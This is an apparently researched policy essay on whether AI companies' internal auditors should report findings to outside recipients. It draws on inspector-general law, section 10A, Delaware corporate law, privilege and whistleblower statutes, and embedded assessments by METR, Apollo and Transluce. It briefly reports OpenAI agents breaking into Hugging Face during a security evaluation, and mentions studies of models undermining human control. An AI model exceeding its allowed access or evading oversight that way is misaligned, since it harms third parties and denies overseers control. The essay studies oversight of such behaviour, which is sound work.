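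The Institute of Internal Auditors, which sets the profession's rules, also keeps disputes inside the organization. Its *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) require a chief audit executive who thinks that managers have accepted too much risk to raise it with senior management and, if that fails, with the board. The standards do not provide for a further step. Auditors may give confidential information to outsiders only if they have a legal or professional duty to disclose it. If the board ignores a warning, the auditor can usually do little except repeat it or resign.

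An inspector general can go to Congress if the agency head ignores a warning. The case for giving an AI company's auditor a similar way to report externally is that a failure of the company's controls could harm people who own no shares and have no say in who is on its board.

### The proposal for AI developers

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) argues that the companies building the most capable general-purpose models should set up internal audit units. Most directors work part-time and rely on executives for information, and the executives may tell them what they want to hear. If an executive reports that tests found no dangerous capabilities in a new model, an auditor could tell the board whether the tests were good enough to find any.

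The unit could also check whether a company keeps its published safety promises. Several developers have said they would pause development if their safeguards proved inadequate. A pause would be very expensive, so the people who judge the safeguards have a strong incentive to find them adequate. The OpenAI directors who dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in 2023 reportedly felt that he had withheld information from them. Schuett cites this case but accepts that nobody can tell whether an audit unit would have changed the outcome.

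The internal auditor Schuett describes reports to the board but not to anyone outside the company. Schuett recommends outside auditors and testers as a complement, because managers often find informal ways to influence an internal unit. Having the unit itself also report to someone outside the company goes further than Schuett did.

Schuett found, from public information, that no frontier developer seemed to have an internal audit unit. That needs some qualification, because Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, as large listed companies, have internal audit departments overseen by their boards' audit committees. But those departments cover the whole business and do not necessarily audit the safety testing of AI models.

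It is less clear what OpenAI and Anthropic have. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (December 2025) still discussed such units mainly as something for developers to set up. It examined what a unit should cover beyond tests of models, how much technical information it needs, whether to use employees or contractors, and how often to audit. Nobody seems to have repeated Schuett's check since then. Either company could settle the question by naming its chief auditor and publishing the unit's charter.

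Both companies have at least accepted a related duty by signing the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025. Its safety chapter commits them to make someone, such as a chief audit executive or head of internal audit, responsible for "systemic risk assurance". This person assesses whether the company's risk controls are adequate, with support from an internal audit unit or its equivalent and from outsiders where appropriate, and reports to the board or another suitable independent body.

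The code does not give that person a direct reporting line to the EU's AI Office. Instead, the company must report serious incidents to the office, with initial deadlines of two to 15 days depending on the harm. A safeguard that failed without hurting anyone might not count as a serious incident.

### Matching the features one by one

A company could copy much of the inspector general model by contract or in its own rules:

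| Feature | Federal inspector general | Possible company version |
|---|---|---|
| Second recipient | Congress | A regulator, a statutory evaluator or an outside assessor |
| Access | A legal right to the agency's records, and subpoenas for outsiders' documents | A board-approved charter that covers all records, code, logs and staff |
| Budget | Congress sees the original request; larger offices have separate accounts | The audit committee sets the budget, and the outside recipient sees the original request |
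| Notice of dismissal | Specific reasons to Congress 30 days ahead | Specific reasons to the outside recipient |
| Deadline | Seven days for the agency head to forward a serious finding | The same, with the chief executive forwarding it |
| Peer review | Another inspector general's office, about every three years | An outside quality assessment, which the profession's standards require at least every five years |

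Access to records would be the easiest feature of the inspector general model to adopt formally, but the board that grants it can also narrow it. An internal auditor also has no subpoena power, so a former employee or a cloud supplier could refuse to answer questions unless a contract required them to.

A good model for the notice of dismissal is the procedure US public companies follow when they change outside accounting firms. The company must tell the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) within four business days and disclose certain recent disagreements with the firm, which then writes a letter saying whether it agrees with the company's account. No such rule covers the head of internal audit, but an AI company could adopt the procedure voluntarily. The auditor's letter would be a useful addition to the inspector general model, because the IG Act gives Congress only the President's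 reasons for removing an inspector general.

Peer review is harder to copy. Inspectors general can review one another's files because they all work for the same government, but Anthropic would not want OpenAI's auditors reading its training records. The reviewer would have to be an accounting firm or another outsider, and few of those have much experience auditing AI safety work.

### What a company has in place of Congress

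Inspectors general also report to Congress, which has its own powers over the agency and answers to its own voters. No company has a comparable second recipient for its audit unit's reports. A company's board has similar power over the chief executive, but stockholders normally elect the directors, who may share the chief executive's interest in keeping a failure quiet.

A legislature that takes an interest in a company does not automatically gain this role. In November 2026 a committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for the full version of a report on the company by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 because the missing material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne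 (2026), replied the same day that commercial secrecy was a reason not to publish the material but did not prevent Anthropic from showing it to the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by December 11.

Byrne has the better argument on that point, since legislatures regularly handle confidential documents. But the committee does not control Anthropic's budget or confirm its executives, and it would struggle to enforce a demand against an American company.

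### Who could receive the findings

An independent board committee is the easiest recipient to arrange for an auditor's findings, because it can read trade secrets and order managers to act. One example is OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Such a committee is a good first recipient and may be more independent than the chief executive's usual advisers, but it cannot replace an outside recipient because it is still part of the organization under review.

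A regulator has legal powers that a parliamentary committee or a nonprofit lacks. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and impose fines. Because of these powers, managers would fear reports to a regulator most, and they might be less open with an auditor who made them. In the United States, the President can probably dismiss the head of any new regulator at will after *Trump v. Slaughter*, so a regulator there would be independent of the company but not of the White House.

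A statutory evaluator would be a public body, or a private one with a role defined by law, that examines companies but doesn't decide whether to punish them. The SAFE AI Act would come close to creating one by placing government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). An internal auditor could then report to evaluators who already knew the company's systems. But the bill is only a discussion draft in Congress, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

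Outside assessors are the only recipients of this kind already working inside the leading American companies. They have the expertise but depend on the company's permission. Under their current agreements they carry out their own assessments, whereas the role described here is to receive reports from an internal audit unit.

### METR's access at Anthropic

On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. Anthropic had promised stronger outside assessment the month before and had signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, but gives them less access and narrower rights to publish.

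EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the METR team's six members use company equipment and work in Anthropic's offices. They have roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff, and Anthropic encourages employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues. The article compared the team to the resident examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison fits the team's daily work but not its authority, since a bank cannot end its examiners' access.

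METR publishes its own conclusions, and Anthropic cannot veto them. The company can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed. Сизов (2026) quotes these terms in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*.

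The first major report after the announcement followed looser rules. From August to October 2026, METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team spent 11 weeks on the study, reviewed staffing and performance data, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks.

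METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was produced under terms that let Anthropic redact "any non-public information", and it discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much they are missing, but they have to take the central estimate largely on trust. A later report under the October terms would better test how narrow the redaction categories are in practice.

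The arrangement has already produced a public disagreement. METR read a private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which covered the danger from AI systems that automate AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but called it "plausible" that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An internal auditor who reached the same conclusion would normally have told only the board.

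### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first outside assessors. Each works within an agreed scope. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information and for a delay before publication. Apollo and Transluce have published the most detail about their terms:

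| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk staff | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
| Publication | Its own assessments, without a company veto | Two reports | One report, with nothing on models used only inside OpenAI |
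| Redactions | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Right to explain limits | Can say whether redactions were justified | Can explain how redactions affect its conclusions | Can list refused requests and say whether redactions mattered |

Apollo Research is investigating whether OpenAI's models try to undermine human control and whether the company would notice (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Apollo cannot publish what employees say in discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes these terms and describes the scope of the other assessments.

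METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire will study how models work internally, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them, and will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work, which seems fair because Goodfire's main audience is the company it is examining.

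Transluce takes no payment for its pilot with OpenAI, but OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it can take disagreements over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, which will receive the unredacted findings. This is the published arrangement closest to dual reporting, but the committee is within the OpenAI organization, and the public will get a redacted version of the findings.

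Altman promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It plans a broader assessment in early 2027 but has not settled the details with OpenAI.

These agreements still improve on some earlier ones. In a pilot in February and March 2026, METR assessed AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It gave each company a private report and needed the companies' approval to disclose any non-public information (METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*).

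### Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act

The closest corporate precedent for an outside reporting line applies to the accounting firms that audit public companies' financial statements. Congress added section 10A to the Securities Exchange Act in 1995. It works in stages:

1. An accounting firm that finds signs of an illegal act must determine whether one probably occurred. If so, it must tell management and make sure that the audit committee knows, unless the matter is clearly trivial.
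2. The firm must report formally to the full board if the act materially affects the financial statements, the company has not taken timely and appropriate action, and this failure would justify a nonstandard audit report or the firm's resignation.
3. The board must notify the SEC within one business day and give the firm a copy of the notice.
4. If the copy does not arrive in time, the firm must resign or send its report to the SEC within one more business day. A firm that resigns must still send the report.

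The company thus gets a chance to correct the problem and then to report itself. If it does neither, the SEC still finds out. The seven-day letter has no such fallback. Section 10A also protects the audit firm from private lawsuits over what it says in its report to the SEC.

Section 10A would rarely cover an AI safety failure, though. It applies to outside accountants, not internal auditors. It also concerns illegal acts that materially affect a company's financial statements, so a company could break its own safety policy for months without triggering it.

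### One finding under two rules

Suppose an AI company has publicly promised to monitor its most capable model whenever employees use it. On Monday, March 1, 2027, the chief auditor confirms that engineers switched off the monitoring for five weeks to save computing power. During that time, an executive told the board that the monitoring was running. Nobody has found any harm, but nobody can rule it out without the missing records.

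**Under a version of section 10A adapted to safety,** the auditor tells management and the audit committee about the problem on March 1. The monitoring is still off on March 15, so the auditor reports formally to the board. The board has until March 16 to notify the regulator. If it does not, the auditor must send the regulator the report by March 17. The regulator therefore learns of the problem 15 or 16 days after the auditor confirmed it.

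Under a seven-day rule, if the auditor sends a finding to the chief executive on March 1, the chief executive must forward it to the regulator by March 8, with any comments. If the chief executive ignores the deadline, the regulator may not learn of the finding unless the rule also specifies what the auditor should do next.

The difference is larger if the company acts quickly. If engineers restore the monitoring on March 3 and the board disciplines the executive, the section 10A version never requires a report to the regulator, but the seven-day rule still does. For a small failure, the section 10A version is better because it rewards prompt repair. But in this case outsiders have a good reason to know, because the company made a public promise and the missing records might conceal harm.

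The best rule would combine the two. The auditor would report serious findings to the chief executive and the audit committee together. The company would then have seven days to forward them with its comments, and if it did not, the auditor would send them directly on the eighth day. The rule should leave out section 10A's resignation option, because an internal auditor who resigns loses a salary and all access to the evidence, while an accounting firm that drops one client still has others.

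### What an outside line would cost

Engineers may speak less openly to an auditor who can report outside the company. They might stop writing down early doubts, or bring lawyers to interviews. Schuett warns that employees may resist even an ordinary audit unit if they fear it will find flaws in their work. OpenAI's confirmation rule partly protects employees, since Apollo cannot simply publish what they tell it, but the rule also gives OpenAI some control over the evidence.

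Limiting the outside line to a short list of findings would protect candor better. The list might include false statements to the board about safety, a publicly promised safeguard that did not operate, and attempts to keep records from the auditor. If a unit wrote 60 reports a year and three met these tests, engineers could expect the other 57 to stay inside the company. A narrow list would also give the auditor fewer chances to pressure managers by threatening an outside report.

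Duplication is already a problem. Apollo and METR will both examine OpenAI's monitoring, and Apollo and Transluce will both examine its tests for deceptive behavior. Schuett writes that boards that receive too many uncoordinated reports can suffer "assurance fatigue" and still miss gaps between the reports. An internal audit unit could reduce the overlap by keeping one list of outside findings and checking whether managers had acted on each, which outsiders on short contracts cannot easily do.

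The most serious objection is that the outside recipient may not be independent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. Gyges also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research center that hosts some of those employees. METR's public disagreement with Anthropic's risk report is evidence against complete capture, but Gyges is right that its authority is revocable. If the outside recipient depends on the company's goodwill, the company can end the arrangement when it becomes inconvenient.

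Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that talk of "auditing" is premature because researchers have no settled way to measure whether AI systems might undermine human control. This is a strong reason not to ask an auditor to certify that a model is safe, but it matters much less for the monitoring example, where the auditor only has to compare a promise with the logs.

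An outside reporting line helps most with failures that occur before a company releases a model. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the final version of a model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Permanent internal auditors could examine that stage every week, and an outside reporting line would make it harder for managers to withhold a serious finding.

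On balance, a narrow outside reporting line seems worthwhile, provided the company also has a competent audit unit. A regulator or statutory evaluator would be the best recipient where the law provides one. Until the law does, an outside assessor with a right to publish is better than no outside recipient.

### What a Delaware board can promise

An auditor who can report outside the company also needs some protection from dismissal. Many large American companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company, are incorporated in Delaware. Delaware law gives the board the power to manage the company unless that law or the company's charter provides otherwise. Boards can normally dismiss officers with or without cause.

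A board can promise its chief auditor a fixed term and a large payment if it dismisses them early. This makes dismissal more expensive but does not prevent it, because courts rarely force an employer to keep a senior employee and usually award money instead. If the contract promised two years' pay at $600,000 a year, the board could remove the auditor for $1.2 million, a very small sum for a company that spends billions on computing.

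The board can also require the audit committee's approval before anyone dismisses the auditor. That protects the auditor from the chief executive but not from the directors, who can usually change the committee's members or its powers.

A promise never to dismiss the auditor without an outsider's consent is riskier. In *Quickturn Design Systems v. Shapiro* (1998), the Delaware Supreme Court struck down a takeover defense that would have restricted a newly elected board for six months, because it took away part of the board's power to manage the company. A court might object to a consent requirement for the same reason, which resembles the majority's argument in *Slaughter*.

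Unlike Congress, a company's owners can change the basic rule fairly easily. The board and stockholders can amend the charter to require an outsider's consent to the auditor's dismissal. Since 2024, Delaware law has also let a company contract with a current or prospective stockholder to require another person's approval before the company takes specified actions. The OpenAI Foundation owns stock in OpenAI's business, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of stock and elects some of the company's directors. Either the foundation or the trust could negotiate such a contract and name an outside body that must approve the auditor's dismissal. The contract should still let the board suspend an auditor who is suspected of misconduct.

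A duty to give notice is the safest promise, because the board remains free to dismiss the auditor. The company could agree to send the outside recipient specific reasons for a dismissal within one business day and to let the auditor reply in writing. It could also keep paying the auditor for 30 days and make the auditor available during that time to answer the recipient's questions. A court might award little money if the company broke the agreement, so the recipient should have the right to announce publicly that it had received no explanation.

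## Legal obstacles to sending an AI company's audit findings outside

Some laws forbid an AI company from sharing certain information with outsiders. But most of the objections its lawyers are likely to raise concern risks, such as losing a legal privilege or inviting a lawsuit. A contract, careful editing of the findings or a short statute could reduce many of these risks.

A hypothetical company, Halden, illustrates the difference. On February 1, 2027, its chief auditor finishes a report on the security of an unreleased model. Through a shared account, 140 engineers and several contractors could copy the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. The logging that would have recorded any copying was off for 19 days. There is no sign that anyone took the weights, but Halden had promised tighter controls in its published safety framework.

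The report also contains a lawyer's advice, details of a cloud supplier's security system, employees' names, a technical appendix on exploiting the weakness, and a page about classified work for the Defense Department. Halden is listed on a US exchange and sells its models in Europe. The law might require Halden to report the weakness, Halden might choose to, or the auditor might report it after Halden refuses.

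### When the law requires a report

California's frontier AI law, SB 53 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025), covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), uses the same thresholds and takes effect on January 1, 2027. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the EU's code of practice sets the deadlines.

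| What has happened | California | New York | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors find a weakness that nobody has exploited | No incident report | No incident report | Usually no incident report |
| A thief copies the weights, but nobody is hurt | No incident report | No incident report | 5 days |
| The theft leads to someone's death | 15 days | 72 hours | 10 days for the death |

A thief could take Halden's best model without triggering either state's incident rule, because both rules cover unauthorized access to weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. This gap is strange, since the authorities could help most before anyone uses the stolen model. If a critical safety incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

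Halden has also broken its own published framework. Both states can fine it for that, up to $1 million per violation in California and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York. But neither law requires a company to report that it has broken its framework. Large developers must send each state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The weakness might appear in that summary if Halden treated it as part of such an assessment.

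State attorneys general enforce these laws, and the European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Securities law also requires listed companies to tell investors about a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. A weakness that nobody has exploited would not normally count as an incident.

Illinois went further in July 2026, when its governor signed a law requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits begin in 2028, and the developer must publish a "high-level summary" within 30 days of receiving each one (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*). The auditor gets access to all necessary materials but must follow the developer's confidentiality rules (DLA Piper,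 2026). An outside auditor might well find Halden's shared account, but the public might learn only that access controls needed work.

### Privilege and selective waiver

If Halden decides to send the report voluntarily, it should worry first about the lawyer's advice in it. Attorney-client privilege lets a client withhold confidential requests for legal advice, and the lawyer's answers, from court proceedings. A client who voluntarily shows them to an outsider generally loses the privilege against everyone. Under a theory called selective waiver, a company could show a privileged document to the government and still withhold it from people who sue the company.

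Most federal appeals courts have rejected that theory. The one covering California did so in a dispute over the rights to Superman. Marc Toberoff, a producer and lawyer, had asked federal prosecutors to investigate a former employee who had taken documents from his files. The prosecutors sent him a subpoena at his request, along with a letter promising not to give the documents to private parties unless the law or a court required it. He then gave them unredacted copies. D.C. Comics, which was suing him, demanded the same documents, and the court ruled that he had given up any privilege in them.

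*In re Pacific Pictures Corporation* (O'Scannlain, 2012) gives the court's reasons for rejecting selective waiver. Privilege exists so that clients will speak frankly to their lawyers, and neither a right to share the advice with an agency later nor a confidentiality agreement signed after the advice does much to make them franker. Only the Eighth Circuit had accepted selective waiver, in 1978, because it feared that companies would otherwise stop hiring outside lawyers to investigate them. Nine other appeals courts had since refused to follow it, and companies had kept hiring those lawyers.

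A dissenting judge in an earlier case had argued that encouraging cooperation with the government also promotes obedience to the law. That is a good argument for a statute, but O'Scannlain thought the choice belonged to Congress, which had repeatedly declined to adopt a general rule.

Halden could not easily preserve the privilege by signing a contract requiring disclosure. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology once argued that it had been forced to give privileged papers to a Defense Department audit agency. The court answered that the university had voluntarily become a defense contractor, according to Mondaq's *Disclosure of Privileged Communications and Work Product to Regulators*. Halden also could not rely on the "common interest" exception, which covers parties pursuing a joint legal strategy, because an assessor judging the company would not be pursuing one with it.

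The simplest fix is for Halden to put the lawyer's advice in a separate document and send the rest. An auditor's findings of fact are usually not privileged, since the auditor writes them to help managers run the company.

Banks have a better solution in a federal statute, 12 U.S.C. 1828(x), which lets them give privileged material to their supervisors without losing the privilege against anyone else. Lathrop GPM's *Commercial Financial Services Brief* explains that banks therefore don't have to choose between making mandatory disclosures and keeping their privilege. It matters which recipients the statute lists. It did not name the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau when the bureau was new, so the bureau had to argue that banks had the same protection when they dealt with it, as Mondaq's *Dodd-Frank Update* recounts. Congress later added the bureau by name.

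Congress has not passed a similar law for AI companies, though Halden might have an argument in New York. The state put its AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks. The federal statute, as quoted in JD Supra's *What's Privilege Got to Do With It*, protects a submission "by any person of any information" to a state bank supervisor in the course of any supervisory or regulatory process. Read literally, that could include an AI developer's submission. But a court might well decide that Congress meant only banking, so Halden would be unwise to rely on this argument. Congress could settle the matter by extending the rule to named AI regulators and evaluators.

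### The rest of the report

The remaining contents raise different problems:

| Part of the report | Rule | Who could act | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halden's own trade secrets | The law protects them only while Halden takes reasonable steps to keep them secret | Nobody can punish Halden for sharing them, but it could lose its rights against copiers | A written duty of confidentiality |
| The cloud supplier's system | A confidentiality clause in the supply contract | The supplier, by suing | The supplier's consent, preferably in the original contract |
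| Employees' names | EU and state privacy laws | Privacy regulators and, in some cases, the employees | Codes in place of names |
| The technical appendix | US export controls | The Commerce Department, or prosecutors for willful violations | A license where one is needed, or removal |
| The classified page | Federal secrecy laws | Prosecutors and the agency that owns the information | Delivery through an approved channel to an official with clearance and a need to know |
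| News that could move Halden's share price | Insider trading law | The SEC, prosecutors and investors | A promise not to trade on it or pass it on |

Only some of these obstacles are real prohibitions. The clearest case is the classified page. Neither Halden nor the auditor can authorize its release, even by contract with an assessor. An assessor with a security clearance would still need a recognized reason to see it. The Defense Department's inspector general would be a more natural recipient.

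Export controls can apply even if the report never leaves the country, because giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen in the United States can count as an export, although permanent residents are exempt. Most of Halden's report, such as the finding that 140 people shared an account, is not controlled technology. The appendix might be, so someone with the right expertise should check it before it goes out. The assessor can usually judge whether Halden has fixed the weakness without working instructions for an attack.

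Privacy law forbids some disclosures and sets conditions on others. EU law requires a legal basis for sharing personal data and safeguards for sending it abroad, but an assessor can judge a company's access controls without knowing which engineer used them.

Securities law is less of an obstacle than it sounds. Regulation FD, the SEC's rule against selective disclosure, targets companies that tip off investors and market professionals, and it exempts disclosures to recipients who agree to keep the information confidential. Halden's lawyers should also ask whether the company has told investors that its weights are secure. If so, the problem is that statement, and keeping the audit report internal would not solve it.

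### Public records and lawsuits

Freedom of information laws generally don't cover the files of a nonprofit assessor or of Congress. A federal agency, however, must release a record on request unless an exemption applies, and one exemption covers confidential business information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information qualifies at least when its owner normally keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Halden should therefore get that assurance in writing before sending an agency its findings. Agencies normally warn a company before releasing such material, and the company can sue to stop the release.

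California exempts three kinds of document from its public records law: reports of critical safety incidents, assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and reports from employees whom SB 53 protects as whistleblowers. A voluntary audit report from Halden might fit none of these, and would then be protected only if one of the state's general exemptions applied. The same findings would have clearer protection from release if the auditor sent them as a whistleblower. New York exempts incident reports and assessments of internal use. Either state could close the gap by adding voluntary safety reports to its exemptions.

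Regulators in different countries may also want to share a report. According to PolicyRisk, US banking agencies can refuse to release information from a foreign regulator if that regulator has stated in writing that release would break its own laws. The rule does not let them withhold it from Congress, or from a US court in a case the government has brought. AI regulators would need a similar law to give each other the same assurance.

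An exemption from public records law does not normally block a subpoena, and a report like Halden's would be useful to someone suing the company. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face and other security incidents. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Its complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (quoted in Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, 2026). In a separate case, the Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI ignored internal safety warnings. Filing these claims does not prove them, but an audit report would be an obvious way to show what managers knew and when.

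This argument against outside reporting is weaker than it first appears. A plaintiff can usually demand an unprivileged report from the company's own files, even if no one else has a copy. Sending the report out mainly makes plaintiffs more likely to know to ask for it. A state agency may also pass what it receives to the attorney general, and New York's office must consider doing so with incident reports. But a report followed by a quick repair helps a company show that it took care. Secrecy has risks too, since California also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

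Congress could reduce the remaining risk by adapting a rule from aviation. Federal law bars litigants in damages cases from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence, although they can still prove the underlying facts in other ways. A similar rule for AI audit reports would remove some of the incentive to write vaguely, but it should not stop a regulator from using a report to enforce the law.

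### When the auditor reports against the company's wishes

If Halden refuses to send the report and the auditor sends it anyway, the auditor's legal protection depends on who receives it. Most of these laws protect reports to government officials, and some also cover complaints inside the company. They generally do not protect an employee who gives confidential findings to a private assessor without permission.

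| Law | Would it cover an auditor? | Which findings? | Who may receive them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes, if the auditor is an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53's safety rules | California's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people in the company |
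| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Yes, at listed companies and their contractors | Suspected fraud or breaches of SEC rules | Federal agencies, Congress and certain people in the company |
| Dodd-Frank Act | Yes, if the auditor reports to the SEC | Suspected securities violations | The SEC |
| Defend Trade Secrets Act | Yes, including contractors | Trade secrets that help report a suspected violation of law | Government officials or a lawyer, in confidence |
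| EU whistleblower directive | Yes, including contractors | Breaches of the AI Act and other listed EU laws | The employer and public authorities, or the public in limited cases |

SB 53 would probably protect Halden's chief auditor, whose job includes checking model security. An auditor who normally reviews expenses and found the shared account by chance might not qualify, and a contractor would not. Late amendments narrowed who qualifies, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Employees who don't qualify can still use California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected legal violations.

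SB 53 protects reports on two grounds. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) fairly criticizes the first, which covers safety warnings only about catastrophic risks, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. But the paper overlooks the second, which covers violations of SB 53 itself. A large developer violates SB 53 if it does not follow its own published framework, so Halden's auditor could report that failure without having to predict a catastrophe.

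The remedies are fairly strong. An employee must show that the protected report contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. A judge can also order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the retaliation would deter other employees from speaking up. An auditor who wants to keep working may value temporary relief more than a large severance payment.

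New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower protection of its own, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out. The state's labor law makes up for much of this by protecting workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety to a supervisor or a public body, even if nobody has broken a law.

Federal securities law gives auditors the usual protection from retaliation, but the SEC generally will not pay them a whistleblower reward for reporting what they learned through their audit work. Exceptions include cases where disclosure is needed to prevent substantial financial harm to the company or investors, or where 120 days have passed since the auditor told the audit committee or another suitable person. This limit on rewards keeps auditors from profiting by bypassing the company they are supposed to help. Halden's auditor would also need a link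 to securities law, such as a false statement to investors about the weights.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives an auditor immunity from trade secret claims, but it does not stop an employer from dismissing them. The EU Whistleblower Directive protects against dismissal, and since August 2026 it has covered reports of AI Act breaches. Because it works through each member country's law, it would help an auditor in Dublin much more reliably than one in San Francisco.

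Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would fill the largest gap in federal law. It would protect AI company employees who report a violation of law or a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. It does not limit this protection to safety staff, so auditors would qualify. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, covering contractors as well as employees, as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Neither version was law when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August.

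### Clauses for an outside reporting agreement

Halden could avoid most of these disputes by agreeing on the terms before the auditor finds anything. The agreement would need at least these clauses:

1. **Permission to report.** The auditor may send listed kinds of finding to a named recipient by a fixed deadline, and doing so does not breach any duty to the company.
2. **Legal advice.** The auditor keeps findings of fact separate from lawyers' advice. Lawyers have two working days to mark privileged passages, and may not delay the rest.
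3. **Confidentiality.** The recipient protects trade secrets, limits access to named people and uses the report only to assess safety.
4. **Other companies' secrets.** Halden gets suppliers' and customers' consent in new contracts and lists any older contract that still prevents disclosure.
5. **Restricted material.** Personal details are coded. Export-controlled and classified passages go in separate annexes, which Halden sends only to people who may lawfully receive them.
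6. **Share trading.** The recipient's staff may not trade in Halden's securities or tip off others while they hold important unpublished information.
7. **Redactions.** Halden gives a reason for every cut. An independent lawyer whom both sides have chosen settles disagreements within five working days.
8. **Passing the report on.** The recipient warns Halden before giving the report to anyone else or answering a subpoena, unless the law forbids a warning. Bank regulators have a comparable model in a statute on GovInfo that sets a procedure for disclosing shared data to third parties.
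9. **Public records.** If the recipient is a government body, it gives a written assurance of privacy, names the exemption it expects to use and tells Halden about any request for the report.
10. **Whistleblowing.** Nothing in the agreement limits anyone's right to contact the authorities, and the warning in clause 8 does not apply to such reports. The auditor's job description includes assessing the risk of critical safety incidents, to bring the post within SB 53.
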